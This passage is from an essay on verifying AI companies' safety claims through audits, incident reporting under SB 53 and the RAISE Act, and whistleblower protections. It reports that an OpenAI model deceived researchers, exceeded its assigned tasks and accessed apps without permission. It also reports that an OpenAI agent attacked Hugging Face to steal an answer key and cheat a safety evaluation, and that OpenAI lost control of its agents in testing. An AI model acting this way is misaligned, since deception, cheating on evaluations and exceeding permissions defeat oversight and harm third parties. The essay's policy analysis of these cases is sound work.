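Another difficulty is that people move between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period in both directions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, illustrates why. By the time it appeared, one member of its writing group had gone to work for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and nothing suggests that either affected it. But the field has few experts, and the companies they might audit are also the most likely to offer them jobs.

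Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, as METR mostly did in its reviews of Anthropic's models. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. To do so, they would need to know, for instance, that the model they tested is the one the company runs and that nobody removed anything from the files before the audit. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

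This scale would help the public interpret claims such as "independent experts examined the model", which could mean anything from two days with a chatbot to months inside the company. But if today's audits are at the first level, even an honest auditor can't yet assure the public that a company isn't feigning. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if more companies bought audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper lists their affiliations on its first page.

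Neither California nor New York requires an audit. A large developer in California must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none did. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Taxpayers, not developers, fund government institutes such as Britain's AISI, but developers give them access voluntarily and could refuse. Congress could change that in the United States. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that members had put forward three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside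 the companies, but none of the three is law.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Until better audits exist, outsiders can look at what a developer gives up. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The New York Times gave a similar reason, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

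One can read this as good evidence that OpenAI is sincere about safety. The new model was apparently much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so the company was giving up something customers would have paid for. Because the tests were internal, OpenAI could instead have released the model with a reassuring summary of them, and outsiders might have taken months to notice what was wrong. A company that cared only about its image would have been tempted to do that.

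But a company that didn't care about safety at all might also have held the model back. An assistant that deceives its users and opens their apps without permission is a bad product. OpenAI was also in legal trouble. In August, California had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena the day after the company confirmed the cancellation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Suppose that shelving the model cost OpenAI $200 million, and that a second attack like the one in July would have cost it $3 billion in damages and lost business. OpenAI would then have expected to save money by shelving the model if it put the chance of such an attack above one in fifteen.

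The sacrifice may also have been fairly small. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. OpenAI lost perhaps several weeks of sales of an improved model and gained some favourable headlines.

The second reading seems stronger to me, at least as an account of what the public can infer. An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less willing to do it, and in September 2026 an insincere company in OpenAI's position would have had several selfish reasons to do the same. The cancellation is better evidence of competence, since the tests found a fault and somebody with enough authority acted on the result. A company would give better evidence of sincerity if it shelved a profitable model over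 a danger its customers would never notice, at a time when no prosecutor was investigating it.

The cancellation also applied only to the model's release. A developer can keep a dangerous model off the market and still run it carelessly on its own computers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions that OpenAI was testing, and the complaint alleges that the company deliberately leaves safeguards out of such models during training and experiments.

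### Incident reports

OpenAI has said it learned of the July attack days later, from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had kept its own records, and state attorneys general drew on its interim technical report when they wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. According to their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office et al., 2026), Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent over several days. The agent was trying to steal an answer key so that it could cheat in a safety evaluation. OpenAI did not help write this record, so outsiders could use it to check the company's assurances about secure testing.

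But victims don't always notice an attack or publish what they find. SB 53 therefore requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give developers 72 hours to report.

The state said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around its controls can also qualify, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Late amendments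 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. These limits exclude most near misses, which are more common than disasters and which a careful company would especially want to study.

The reports that developers must file are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises the incidents and combines them. The summary may help legislators see how often things go wrong, but it won't help a customer decide whether to believe a particular company, because she can't tell whose incidents they were. The public learned from the November lawsuit, not from an incident report, that OpenAI had told the Attorney General of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents in testing.

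Even a public list of incidents would need careful reading, because a company that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A short list may be a sign of either safety or neglect. Readers would have to know how hard each company had searched, much as a patient comparing surgeons' death rates has to know which surgeons take the dangerous cases.

### Whistleblowers

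Employees often know whether a company's safety claims are true, and they are harder to control than documents. SB 53 protects some of them. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the complaint.

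A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed this definition, and the Legislature's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties is not covered either, though California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports that the company broke the act. New York's legislators left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act.

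A credential is harder to fake when the law protects more of the people who know about the deception, because the company needs all of them to keep quiet. Suppose that twenty people know a published safety claim is false, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. There is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one will report it. If only five have legal protection and the rest stay silent, the chance falls to 23 per cent. For the company in the earlier example, with its $50 million in contracts, even a 64 per cent chance of being reported would not be a sufficient deterrent if the fine were $1 million, but it would be more than sufficient if the fine were $300 million.

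Legal protection makes an employee's complaint slightly weaker evidence on its own, because she risks less by speaking than Elgin's nurse did. The Attorney General can make up for this by investigating, which he could not do if she had said nothing. The public may have to wait to learn of the complaint, since employees' reports are also exempt from the public records law and the act does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper instead.

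### Do disclosure duties reward good paperwork?

Most of these laws require developers to write things down, and a critic may say they will simply reward the companies with the best writers. The Nimrod's long, expensive safety case failed to prevent the accident. Brundage and colleagues also fear that their own proposal could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Parts of SB 53 are open to this criticism. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must contain seven items, including the company's website address, the model's release date and the languages it supports, but none of the seven shows whether the model is safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same seven for New York. Large developers in California must also summarize their risk assessments. But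 once every large developer has to publish a report, publishing one no longer distinguishes a company from its rivals. In the even-odds example, both percentages rise to 100 and the probability stays at 0.5.

A company can still distinguish itself by what it writes in the report, because SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Critics can therefore hold a company to the framework it publishes. The danger is that companies will respond by writing frameworks that nobody can break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI is right about what it meant, it did not break the framework.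 But a company that expects fines for breaking clear promises has a reason to make ambiguous ones, and lawyers may advise even a sincere company to do so.

Scrapping the duty to disclose would not solve this. Without a framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct with, and California's complaint depends on assurances OpenAI had given. Disclosures are useful when somebody checks them against other evidence. *Trust but Verify* describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims, and argues that the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

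One provision of SB 53 would make such checks easier. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't provide for routine inspections of these full versions. If state engineers opened a few at random each year, without warning, and repeated some of the tests described in them, a company would find it much harder to write a good report about tests it had never properly run.
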